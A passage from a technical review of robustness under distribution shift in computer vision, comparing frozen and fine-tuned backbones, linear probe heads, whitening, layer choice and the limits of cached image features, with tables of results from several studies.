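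| 42 | 0.029 | 0.183 | 0.128 | −0.116 |
| 43 | 0.012 | 0.185 | 0.069 | 0.265 |
| 44 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.132 | 0.047 |

On lightbox the interaction is positive for every seed (0.154, 0.173 and 0.053), so the frozen experiment clearly understated the benefit of augmentation. On sunlamp it is −0.244, 0.196 and −0.085, which varies too much between seeds to show that the frozen experiment overstated the benefit. For seed 43, augmentation still helped more on sunlamp than on lightbox after the backbone was trained. Dolgov also reran one of the trained, augmented models on different hardware, and its sunlamp error changed by 0.142, more than most of the effects in the last column.

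Dolgov's explanation is that the augmentation imitates smooth changes of light, so it resembles the lightbox photographs more than the sunlamp ones, though it matches neither well. With a frozen backbone, only the head can learn from the altered images. If the last stage is trained, it also adapts to them and picks up their bias towards diffuse light. This is plausible, but the follow-up tests didn't confirm it. Dolgov had expected the blur and noise to do harm under harsh light, but removing them lowered the sunlamp error for only two of the three seeds.

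### More data for the head or a trained last stage

Dolgov also compared two ways of improving the system without augmentation: giving the frozen backbone's head more images and richer features, and training the last stage.

| System | Synthetic | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, 4,000 images, 1,000 ImageNet class scores as features | 1.651 | 1.962 | 2.040 |
| Frozen, 28,000 images, 2,048 features | 1.030 | 1.761 | 1.986 |
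| The same with a better-tuned head | 0.929 | 1.751 | 2.001 |
| Last stage trained, 28,000 images | 0.317 | 1.166 | 1.534 |

With the backbone frozen, more data and richer features cut the synthetic error by 0.620 but the sunlamp error by only 0.054, which is less than twice the variation between seeds. Better tuning of the head reduced the synthetic error but not the sunlamp error. Training the last stage of the backbone then cut the synthetic error by a further 0.71 and the sunlamp error by 0.45. A study that used only frozen features would have concluded that the sunlamp error could hardly be reduced, which is wrong for the same network once its last stage is trained.

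Dolgov fitted every head only to synthetic images, so these results also do not show that the frozen features lack information about orientation under harsh light.

Neither caching the features nor retraining the head explains the result. A head gave the same errors on cached features as with the backbone running, and retraining that head on the cache changed its sunlamp error by about 0.06, roughly the difference between seeds.

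The other check tested whether changes in normalisation statistics alone could have produced the gain. A ResNet-50 has layers that rescale each internal feature by a stored mean and variance, and training the last stage changes these statistics as well as the weights. Dolgov re-estimated the statistics on the synthetic images, left the weights unchanged and trained a new head. The errors got worse on all three sets, to 1.394, 2.064 and 2.107. The control isn't exact, because it changed the statistics throughout the network, while training changed them only in the last stage. Still, it makes it unlikely that the statistics explain the improvement.

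The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion about which system is more robust. From synthetic images to sunlamp, the error of the frozen system without augmentation rises by 0.96 and that of the trained system by 1.22. The frozen system looks more robust by this measure because its error rises less, but it is less accurate on every test set.

The same thing happens with uncertainty estimates. Dolgov gave each prediction a cone of possible orientations, wide enough to contain the true orientation for 90% of held-out synthetic images. On sunlamp, the frozen system's cones contained the true orientation 53% to 59% of the time, and the trained system's only 9% to 13%. But the trained system's cones covered less than 1% of all possible orientations, while the frozen system's covered nearly half, which makes them useless for steering.

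This is a small study by one author, with one architecture, one benchmark and three seeds. Dolgov trained only the last stage, so fine-tuning the whole backbone might give different results. The lowest error on real images was 0.987 radians (about 57 degrees), which is far too large for navigation. For the experiments added after peer review, Dolgov wrote down the predictions and decision rules before opening the results, which makes it less likely that the analysis was chosen to fit the results. The study is good evidence that training a backbone can change which kind of shift a method helps with, but it can't show how often this happens.

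### Artefacts on tissue slides

*Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no interaction. The task was to mark tumour and stroma, the supporting tissue, in breast-tissue images. Real slides often have folds, pen marks, dust or blurred patches. The researchers cut such artefacts out of other slides and pasted them onto half of the training images.

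The backbone was CONCH v1.5, a vision transformer with about 303 million parameters, pretrained on tissue images. The head had 12.2 million parameters. The test used 288 images, each with new artefacts covering about 30% of its area. The scores are macro Dice, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over the two tissue types. A perfect match scores 1.

| Backbone | Ordinary training | With pasted artefacts | Gain |
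|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.8231 | 0.8840 | 0.0609 |
| Trained | 0.8362 | 0.8956 | 0.0594 |

The gain was positive for all three seeds in both rows. The interaction was −0.0015, with a standard deviation of 0.0382 across seeds. Taken at face value, the gain measured in the frozen experiment was correct to within a fraction of a point.

Three seeds are too few to be confident of that. A standard 95% interval calculated from those figures runs from about −0.10 to +0.09, so the data are compatible with an interaction larger than the gain. Parreño Centeno and colleagues therefore treat the result as descriptive and do not claim that freezing makes no difference.

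The two studies' results may conflict for several reasons. In the pathology study, training the backbone added only about 0.013 to the score. The backbone had been pretrained on tissue images, so its features probably suited the task already. The researchers also fitted the head before training the backbone and gave the backbone a learning rate ten times lower than the head's, both of which tend to limit changes to the features. Dolgov's ImageNet features were a poor match for the task, and training one stage cut the synthetic error by more than two-thirds. A frozen result seems more likely to hold when training would barely change the backbone, but two studies are not enough to confirm this.

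The tests also differ in how closely they matched the augmentation. In the pathology study, the test artefacts were new, but the same procedure pasted them in, so the model was trained on nearly the same problem it was tested on. Dolgov's augmentation did not closely resemble either set of real photographs. Training the head may be enough to get most of the benefit of a well-matched augmentation, while the effect of a poorly matched one may depend more on how the backbone responds to it.

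### Whether the best backbone stays the best

Researchers also use linear probes to choose which backbone to fine-tune. This works if probing and fine-tuning rank backbones in a similar order. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) checked this with 26 models pretrained on ImageNet without labels. They scored each model on ImageNet with a linear probe, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and by fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labelled images. They then tested the models on eleven other datasets.

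The rankings were compared with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On ImageNet, the probe's ranking had an average correlation of 0.90 with the rankings from the other methods. Full fine-tuning had the lowest average correlation, at 0.79. The ImageNet probe was also the best overall predictor of rankings on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.85.

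Probing on ImageNet predicted fine-tuned performance on other datasets better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet did. Rankings from full fine-tuning correlated at only 0.73 with fine-tuned rankings on datasets with new classes, and at 0.61 on datasets with new visual styles. The best predictor of fine-tuned performance on the other datasets was fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels. Marks and colleagues suggest this is because the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a tenth of ImageNet.

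At a correlation of 0.85, probing would put about one pair of models in six in the wrong order if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Most of those pairs would be models with similar accuracy. Some of the errors are systematic. Vision transformers had higher fine-tuned accuracy than ResNets with the same probing accuracy, and this held for two pretraining methods that were available with both architectures. Probing therefore tends to underestimate the fine-tuned accuracy of transformers relative to ResNets.

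These figures also measure how well a backbone transfers to a new task rather than how robust it is, because the researchers trained on each new dataset's own labelled images. A robustness test keeps the classifier fixed and changes the images. Robustness rankings could agree less well, and the lower correlations for new styles are a reason to suspect that they do.

The system around the backbone can change the ranking even when the backbone stays frozen. Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, put four image backbones into two released robot-control models, SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.3 billion), which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into arm movements. They trained only a small linear layer connecting the image backbone to the rest of the model. The scores are mean squared errors between predicted and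 recorded movements, so lower is better. One set of tasks varies where objects are and the other varies which objects appear.

| Image backbone | SmolVLA, positions | SmolVLA, objects | π0.5, positions | π0.5, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0706 | 0.0628 | 0.0267 | 0.0215 |
| DINOv2 (small) | 0.0734 | 0.0675 | 0.0256 | 0.0217 |
| FastViT | 0.0929 | 0.0794 | 0.0283 | 0.0221 |
| RepViT | 0.1557 | 0.1351 | 0.0459 | 0.0357 |

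SigLIP was best on both sets of tasks in the small model. In the large one, DINOv2 was slightly ahead on positions and the top three were almost tied on objects. RepViT came last every time. DINOv2's lead of 0.0011 is smaller than the variation between seeds, so it is safer to say that SigLIP's lead disappeared than that DINOv2 overtook it.

Zeng and She also retrained and tested the SigLIP version on images with randomly shuffled pixels. This raised the error on the large model's position tasks by only 3.9%, so the ranking there may depend more on colours than on where things are. They also briefly tried training the image backbones with LoRA, which lowered the error by 9% to 22% in the four cases they tried. However, they used one seed and only two of the backbones, so these results can't show whether the ranking would change.

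Both studies indicate that testing frozen features, which takes little compute, is a good way to eliminate weak backbones but a much less reliable way to pick the best of the strongest few.

### Effective robustness

Training a backbone usually improves in-distribution accuracy, and models that do better in-distribution usually do better on shifted data too. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and others proposed in 2020, separates this expected improvement from anything extra. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, calculate it by first training many baseline models from scratch and plotting their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. For many shifts the points fall close to a straight line once both accuracies are put through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With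 a fitted slope a and intercept b, a model's effective robustness is

A_out − Φ(a Φ⁻¹(A_in) + b)

Suppose baseline models with 80% in-distribution accuracy typically get 60% on the shifted data, and those with 70% typically get 45%. A pretrained model that gets 80% and 68% then has an effective robustness of 8 points. A frozen model that gets 70% and 58% has an effective robustness of 13 points but is less accurate on both sets. High effective robustness is therefore not a sufficient reason to deploy a model.

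Dolgov drew similar lines through the results of six frozen systems, using errors instead of accuracies. For each radian of improvement on synthetic images, error fell by 0.32 radians on lightbox images and 0.11 on sunlamp images. Extending those lines to the synthetic error of the system with a trained last stage gives predictions nearly 0.4 radians too high on both real sets, so training the backbone reduced real-image error more than the frozen systems' trend predicts. The size of this difference is only approximate because the lines are extended well beyond the frozen systems' range.

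### Extrapolation and biased data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used effective robustness to study which failures pretraining can fix. They compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on two billion captioned images.

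They explain the difference with a logistic regression. The model has weights w, and all its training inputs lie in a subspace W, which means that some directions of variation never occur in the training data. As in Kumar and colleagues' linear network, gradient descent never changes the part of w at right angles to W. Inside W, if the loss has a minimum at all, exactly one solution reaches it. Training therefore ends at

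ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init at right angles to W)

where w* depends only on the training data and w_init is the starting point, which pretraining supplies. Pretraining can change how the model treats inputs with new kinds of variation. It can't change how the model treats inputs like those it trained on, however biased the training data are.

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the test set has mostly outdoor cats, it contains no kind of photograph that was missing from training, and the classifier fails because its training data were biased. If the training photographs were taken by day and the test photographs at night, the classifier has to extrapolate. The theory predicts that pretraining helps with the night photographs but not with the outdoor cats.

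Experiments on ImageNet mostly support this. The researchers created two shifts by changing only how often things occurred, for example with a colour tint that matched the label in training but not in the test. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to these shifts, but they had a good deal to two shifts that introduced something new, an unfamiliar tint and upside-down images. The researchers also split three real test sets into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that could not. Pretraining helped more with the unfamiliar images on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but barely helped with either kind on ImageNet-V2. The researchers suggest that ImageNet-V2 is harder without being truly unfamiliar. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

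The theory doesn't apply directly to frozen features, because these experiments fine-tuned the whole model. When the backbone is frozen, pretraining determines the features of every image, familiar or not, and a better backbone can make the useful cue easier for a head to learn. This is probably why ConvNeXt Large did so well on Waterbirds after Izmailov and colleagues fitted its head to balanced data. Even there, it was the balanced data that removed the bias.

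Fine-tuning a pretrained model on biased data leaves it biased, which is some reason to expect that a remedy that works on a frozen backbone will still help after fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model and applying Deep Feature Reweighting, separately and together, on satellite images. The test images were taken in later years than the training images, and some regions were rare in the training data. Each method gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave more. The two methods also corrected largely different images.

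A second test used CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. The researchers took photographs of women and edited a copy of each to change only the hair colour, so that nothing else in the set could predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these images gave higher effective robustness than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, and overall accuracy remained high. The set contained no men, so the model must have relied on its pretraining to generalise to them.

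Both remedies change the data that the final classifier learns from. Group DRO's failure on CelebA without strong regularisation suggests that remedies that only reweight the loss are less likely to still work once the backbone is trained.

Results about extrapolation are harder to carry over to a trained backbone, because they depend on how well the features suit the new images and how training changes those features. Fine-tuning can distort good features and lose robustness that the frozen backbone had. But Dolgov's features were poor for the task, and most of the improvement on real photographs came from training them.

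## How the head and the data used to fit it change the result

Training the backbone can change a robustness conclusion because it changes the features, but fitting the head on different data can also change the score by tens of points, even with the same features. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect breast cancer in each image. With one set of features, a linear head scored 55% on images from a new hospital, little better than guessing. Another linear head on the same features scored 87%, and the only difference was that it had been fitted on some of the new hospital's images.

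### Refitting the head on out-of-distribution data

Those scores come from Shi and colleagues, who found the same effect in their experiment with digits and vehicles. To separate the head's bias from the quality of the features, they fitted two linear heads to each frozen backbone, one on in-distribution images and the other on out-of-distribution images. On the real datasets, they fitted the second head on 10% of the out-of-distribution test set and used the other 90% as test data.

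They compared supervised features with features from three self-supervised methods and several autoencoders. The self-supervised methods learn to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture, while autoencoders learn to compress a picture and reconstruct it. Besides Camelyon17, the datasets included satellite images (FMoW) and CdSprites, a set of simple drawings in which colour predicts the shape in training but not in the test. They also made versions of Camelyon17 in which the hospital partly or fully predicted the label in training. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy with the in-distribution head, then with the refitted head.

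| Dataset | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CdSprites, colour always matches shape | 33% → 44% | 33% → 83% | 33% → 53% |
| Camelyon17 | 79% → 87% | 81% → 90% | 55% → 87% |
| Camelyon17, correlation 0.5 | 78% → 82% | 78% → 86% | 66% → 86% |
| Camelyon17, correlation 1 | 68% → 73% | 77% → 81% | 65% → 83% |
| FMoW, worst group | 29% → 36% | 22% → 30% | 16% → 23% |

The head can change the ranking of the features. With a correlation of 0.5, autoencoder features are 12 points behind the other two kinds when the head is fitted in-distribution. After refitting, they are level with the self-supervised features and about five points ahead of the supervised ones. On FMoW, all three gain about seven points from refitting and the order stays the same.

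On CdSprites, every in-distribution head scores 33%, which is chance with three shapes. This score is weak evidence about the quality of either the features or the heads, because if colour and shape always go together in training, the labels don't show which one the head should predict. The refitted head gets that information from its new training images. Supervised features still do badly after refitting, because the backbone could predict every label from colour without learning shape. When colour and shape matched imperfectly in training, refitted heads on both supervised and self-supervised features classified the shapes perfectly.

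Refitting the head tests whether the features contain the needed information in a form that a linear rule can use. It also shows the performance a hospital could expect if it labeled some of its own images. It does not show how a system will perform at a hospital that supplies no labels. On the original Camelyon17, autoencoder and supervised features look equally good after refitting, but without labels from the new hospital, the supervised system would be better by 24 points.

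Shi and colleagues also report a "shift sensitivity", which is the in-distribution accuracy of the original head minus the out-of-distribution accuracy of the refitted one. The two accuracies come from different heads, so no single system suffers that drop. The measure can also make features look robust when they were poor to begin with. On FMoW, the sensitivity is 5 points for autoencoders and 38 for supervised features, yet the supervised features are 13 points more accurate on the shifted images.

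All these backbones were trained on the task's own images, so the results may not hold for large pretrained models. *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models* (Heim, 2023) tested several such models and found that linear probes failed to generalise to the shifted data on some benchmarks. Some probes fitted directly on shifted data had low accuracy even on their own training images, and Heim concluded that linear probes can't transfer accurately with some of these backbones.

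Low training accuracy is stronger evidence of a limit in the features than low test accuracy, because a biased training set can't explain it. It could still come from too much regularization or too little training. Even if the linear head fit the training data as well as it could, the information might be in another layer, or in a form that only a nonlinear head can use.

### Why a linear head prefers high-variance directions

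The scale of the features also affects which cue a head relies on. Holstege and colleagues derive this for a two-class head with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a single weight vector w, and features centred on zero.

Images differ a lot along some directions in feature space and very little along others. The eigenvectors u_k of the features' covariance matrix are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance along u_k. Whitening describes each image by its position along these directions, rescaled so that each has variance 1:

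z_k = (u_k · x) / √λ_k

If we also define v_k = √λ_k (u_k · w), the scaling cancels in the score but not in the size of the weights:

w · x = Σ v_k z_k

‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / λ_k

So a linear head with the usual L2 penalty minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i v · z_i) + (τ/2) Σ v_k² / λ_k

Here v_k is the change in the score when an image moves one standard deviation along direction k. The penalty for a given change is smaller when the variance along that direction is larger. If a spurious direction has variance 25 and a core direction has variance 1, the same change in the score has a penalty of 0.04 in the spurious direction and 1 in the core direction.

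A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The spurious feature is +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training images. The head minimises the average squared error plus ‖w‖² instead of the logistic loss, which keeps the arithmetic exact. The table gives each feature's contribution to the correct answer, and the head is right when their sum is positive.

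| Features | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Total when the cue matches | Total when it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.28 | ±0.56 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| Standardised | 0.40 | ±0.24 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Whitened | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On raw features, the head misclassifies every image with a misleading cue, although the core feature alone would classify them all correctly. Standardising gives each feature unit variance, here by dividing the spurious feature by 5, and the head then classifies these images correctly. Whitening also removes the correlation between the two features, so the penalty only shrinks the unpenalised solution, which uses the core feature alone.

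A weaker penalty would also help in this example, since even the head on raw features classifies every image correctly when the penalty is below about 0.47‖w‖². But removing the penalty often doesn't solve the problem in practice. With thousands of features, a linear head can often separate the training images perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then approaches the direction of the separating head with the smallest ‖w‖, which has the same bias toward high-variance directions.

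Whitening removes the advantage of scale, but a spurious cue can still help predict the label. Holstege and colleagues prove a formula for the weights on noisy versions of these two features, alongside a very large number of pure noise features. With the same 90% match and a noise variance of 0.01, the core feature gets a weight of 0.97 and the spurious one, after adjusting for its scale, gets 0.02. With a noise variance of 1, the weights are 0.40 and 0.24. At this higher noise level, the cue adds information about the label, so even a whitened head uses it.

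### Whitening and standardising real features

On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. On CelebA, it also brought significant gains over both. Holstege and colleagues fitted the heads to the ordinary training images, giving both classes equal weight. They didn't use group labels, even to choose the penalty.

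The two Waterbirds gains imply that standardising, a routine step that Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) includes, lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. The theory gives a reason for whitening to beat standardising. Standardising rescales each of the 2,048 features separately and leaves the correlations between them, so a cue that affects many features at once can still have a large variance. The theory doesn't explain why standardising did worse than leaving the features alone, because standardising also moved the heads away from high-variance directions, though less than whitening did.

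Whitening can also inflate noise, because it divides by the variance in each direction and some directions have almost none. In simulations, plain whitening did badly when there were about as many noise features as training images. The researchers therefore used a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated eigenvalues to make them more reliable. On the real benchmarks, the shrinkage estimator's advantage over plain whitening was not statistically significant.

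Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text task in which the spurious cue is a negation word. The researchers suggest that negation is not a high-variance feature and may even be needed for the task. Methods that target spurious correlations had already mostly moved the head away from high-variance directions, and adding whitening to them helped little. It improved DFR on Waterbirds but not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI, and it lowered the score of NeuronTune, which removes suspect features before fitting the head, by 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

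These gains may also depend on using fine-tuned backbones, where the background could have unusually large variance. In a backbone that has only been pretrained, the high-variance directions might be the useful ones, and whitening could then do harm.

### Which layer to use

A head can also give quite different results on an earlier layer than on the last one. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze networks that had been trained on the task and fitted a linear head to each layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious cues.

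| Benchmark | Data used to fit the head | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Biased training set | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | Biased training set | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | Biased training set | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Waterbirds | Group-balanced held-out set | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | Group-balanced held-out set | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | Group-balanced held-out set | 76.4% | 79.6% |

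Changing the layer adds 8 to 26 points when the head is fitted on biased data, but at most about three when it is fitted on plenty of balanced data. When the balanced data was at most 3% of the held-out set, earlier layers led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. The choices of layer and fitting data are therefore partly substitutes, and an experiment that varies only one of them can easily overstate its importance.

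Uselis and Oh call the biased-data setting "zero-shot", but they still chose the layer and the head's settings on held-out data with group labels. For someone without such data, in-distribution accuracy would be a poor guide to which layer to pick, because it usually peaks at or near the last layer. They attribute this to the last layer being the most specialised to the training set. In CelebA, for example, test images from the rare groups lie much further from the training images of the same group in the last layer than in earlier ones.

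Using an earlier layer helped vision transformers less than it helped a ResNet-18. With plenty of out-of-distribution data, it added 16.8 points for the ResNet-18 on coloured digits, 6.3 on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100-C. The corresponding changes for transformers were +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points.

The most extensive evidence for large pretrained transformers is *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, which covers heads attached inside each block as well as at its output, across 15 models and 18 datasets. Each block contains a small network that widens each vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the vector again. Attaching the head just after the nonlinear function worked best in 65% of the model-dataset combinations, and attaching it at the usual block output worked best in only 6%.

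The average gains were modest and shrank with more extensive pretraining. Among models with 307 million parameters, the best position beat the last layer's output by 4.4 points for an older supervised transformer, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 1.7 for DINOv3. These figures are upper limits because the best position was chosen by test accuracy. Always using the activations in the last block gained 2.3, 1.3 and 0.4 points, respectively.

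The differences are larger than average on images far from the pretraining data. With DINOv3, the best position added 7.0 points on Quickdraw, a set of rough doodles, and nothing on pet photographs. When the researchers fitted heads on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the gain grew with the severity of the corruption, and the best layer moved earlier. Morik, Ciernik and colleagues (2026) learn a combination of all the layers instead of choosing one, and also find that tasks close to the pretraining data rely on the last layer.

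### Pooling and nonlinear heads

A vision transformer produces one vector per image patch and usually an extra "class token" meant to summarise the image. A linear head needs a single vector, so the researcher must use the class token or combine the patch vectors, for example by averaging them. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), much of the useful information remains spread across the patches, so a head that uses a single token can understate a backbone's quality. Attentive probing instead learns how much weight to give each patch.

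Pooling may also explain why two studies disagree about which layer to use. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) used the class token of one 86-million-parameter transformer. On images unlike its pretraining data, heads attached just after the nonlinear function were most accurate in intermediate layers and far less accurate in the last ones. The later study of 15 models, by several of the same researchers and others, averaged the patches and recommends attaching the head at that same point in the last block. The studies also differ in their models and datasets, so pooling may not be the reason. Still, a rule for choosing the layer may not hold under a different kind of pooling.

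In the class-token study, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise was 63.4% just after the nonlinear function and 59.9% just before it. The vectors are equally wide at both positions, so the extra width can't fully explain why the position after the function works. A linear head attached there amounts to a nonlinear head on the vectors that enter this small network, with a hidden layer already fitted during pretraining. This position doesn't help on clean CIFAR-10, where it scored 85.3%, against 92.1% for the usual block output.

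Uselis and Oh tested nonlinear heads by adding a hidden layer of 512 units and fitting it on corrupted images. On the last layer of a ResNet-18, the nonlinear head raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 70.3% to 71.0%. Moving a linear head to the best earlier layer raised it to 75.7%, and a nonlinear head there did no better. For a transformer, the best linear head scored 76.0% and the best nonlinear head 77.1%. Across the layers tested on CIFAR-100-C, adding the hidden layer changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +3.7 points.

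The last layer of the ResNet had apparently lost information that neither kind of head could recover. However, the earlier layers kept separate values for different parts of the image, while the last one had been averaged over the whole image. When the researchers compressed every layer to 512 numbers, the best earlier layer still led by 4.7 points, so the number of features doesn't explain the gap. But the compressed features could still carry information about position, so part of the earlier layers' apparent advantage may come from not averaging.

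## What a store of clean features leaves out

The vectors in a feature cache depend on choices about how the images were processed, many of them software defaults, and changing those choices requires running the backbone again. A cache of clean features also rules out any robustness method that alters the images or adjusts the backbone.

### What caching fixes

Crop and resolution determine how much detail reaches the backbone. If a script shrinks the shorter side of a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph to 256 pixels, a mark 30 pixels wide becomes less than 3 pixels wide, and no head can recover the detail inside it. Default input sizes range from 224 to 448 pixels across the 47 backbones tested in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), so comparing backbones at their default settings partly compares resolutions.

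Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one old pixel for each new one, while bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of several. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) noted that model developers rarely describe their resizing method. It also noted that the JPEG standard doesn't require identical decoding, so two programs can turn the same file into slightly different pixels.

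*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such differences by training ImageNet classifiers with one set of software and testing them with another. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Change after training | ResNet-50 (76.4%) | ViT-Base (84.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different JPEG decoder | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Different resizing method, average | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Different resizing method, worst case | 1.69 | 0.74 |
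| Different colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 8-bit numbers in place of 32-bit | 0.06 | 1.12 |
| All changes together | 3.95 | 2.89 |

(The combined figure for ResNet-50 includes a change in how one layer rounds the size of its output.) These losses are small, but many robustness methods also differ by only small amounts. A team that caches features with one image library and deploys with another could lose as much accuracy as it gained from a better head.

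Storing features as 16-bit numbers halves the size of the cache and probably does little harm. The evidence is indirect, because *SysNoise* lowered the precision of the network, not the stored features.

Normalisation needs more care. The batch normalisation layers in a ResNet rescale each internal value a to

γ(a − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned. In inference mode, μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation stored during training. In training mode, the layer calculates them from the current batch of images, so a picture's features depend on which other pictures happen to be in its batch. Suppose the stored values are μ = 2 and σ = 1, and dark photographs lower the average of a to 0.5. Inference mode then gives an average of −1.5 before γ and β, while current statistics bring it back to 0.

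If the backbone is left in training mode, a batch normalisation layer normalises each image's features using the mean and variance of the whole batch. This can cancel a change in lighting, but it can also remove useful information. When the files are sorted by class, each batch contains a single class, and the layer subtracts much of what distinguishes that class from the others. Most vision transformers avoid the problem because they normalise each image using only its own values.

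### Methods that need another pass

Because random image augmentation needs a new backbone pass for every altered picture, one cache of clean features can't show whether it helps.

A store of clean features also cannot be used to test methods that adapt the network's normalisation statistics to shifted test images. Normalisation layers occur throughout the network, so changing their means and standard deviations changes everything computed after them. A researcher can standardise the cached test vectors using the mean and standard deviation of those vectors, but that adjusts only the network's final output.

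TENT, a well-known adaptation method, also changes γ and β to make the classifier's predictions more confident. The adapted features therefore depend on the head, so a researcher can't compute them before choosing one. Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. When *SysNoise* applied TENT to the small software differences in the table, ResNet-50's accuracy loss from a different decoder rose from 0.98 to 4.81 points.

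Caching several versions of each image makes more experiments possible. A researcher can train heads on a fixed set of augmented views, average predictions over views, or penalise a head whose predictions differ between views of the same picture. The researcher can also re-estimate the normalisation statistics once on the test set, since this doesn't involve the head, but doing so requires a second cache.

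For 50,000 images and the 768 features of a ViT-B/16, 20 augmented views take

50,000 × 20 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 3.1 GB

or half that with 16-bit numbers. This still fits in a laptop's memory. Storing all 196 patch vectors for every view takes about 600 GB, which does not. For the whole ImageNet training set, one vector per view comes to about 79 GB.

Storing 20 augmented views of each image takes 20 backbone passes per image, as many as training one head for 20 epochs with fresh augmentation, so compared with that training, the cache saves computation only from the second head onward. However, over 100 epochs a head sees each stored view five times, whereas live augmentation would supply 100 different views. If accuracy is still rising between 10 and 20 stored views, results from the cache probably understate how much the augmentation can improve accuracy.

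### Augmenting the features themselves

Bär and colleagues tried randomly altering the stored vectors during head training, an alternative that takes less compute. They adapted 18 operations from image augmentation and applied them to cached patch features from a large vision transformer. They trained the head, which combined the patches with a small attention module, on 1 to 25 ImageNet photographs per class. The table gives the head's accuracy without augmentation, then the change in percentage points from some of the operations.

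| Change to the features | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 78.8% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| Brightness | +4.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Brightness, separately for each feature | +6.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Posterise (fewer distinct values) | +3.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Contrast | +2.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Rotation | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

All five geometric operations, which rotate, shear or shift the grid of patches, lowered accuracy at every training size. A plausible reason is that each patch vector contains information about its position and surroundings, so a rotated grid of features doesn't match the features of any rotated photograph.

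With one image per class, the best combination, brightness followed by posterise, added 7.7 points and reached 65.6%, still below the 66.5% scored by a plain linear probe on the same backbone. With five or more images per class, the augmented head beat the probe. On seven other datasets, per-feature brightness raised average accuracy by 4.4 points with one image per class and by 1.0 with 25. These tests show that the method helps a head learn from few examples, but none used shifted images, so they don't show whether it makes the head more robust.

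"Brightness" is also a misleading name for what happens to the features. The method rescales the feature values to lie between 0 and 1, adds a random number u to all of them, and reverses the rescaling. The result is

f′ = f + u(f_max − f_min)

If the values run from −3 to 5 and u is 0.1, every value rises by 0.8. Brightening the photograph instead changes the pixels the backbone receives, and the resulting features need not rise by equal amounts. A backbone that is largely insensitive to exposure might return almost the same vector, while another might shift it in a direction that also separates day from night.

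The feature version can teach a linear head to give every class the same sum of weights. Adding c to every feature changes the score of class k by c times the sum of that class's weights, so equal sums leave the predictions unchanged. This restricts the head in only one direction of feature space.

When each feature j gets its own random offset, with u between −v and v, the average squared error of a linear head with weights w increases by

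(v²/3) Σ w_j² R_j²

where R_j is the feature's range, treated here as constant across images. This is a weight penalty that is stronger for features with a wide range, so it works against the preference for high-variance directions that Holstege and colleagues described. The attention head is not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to these experiments. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit could come from regularisation and have little to do with lighting.

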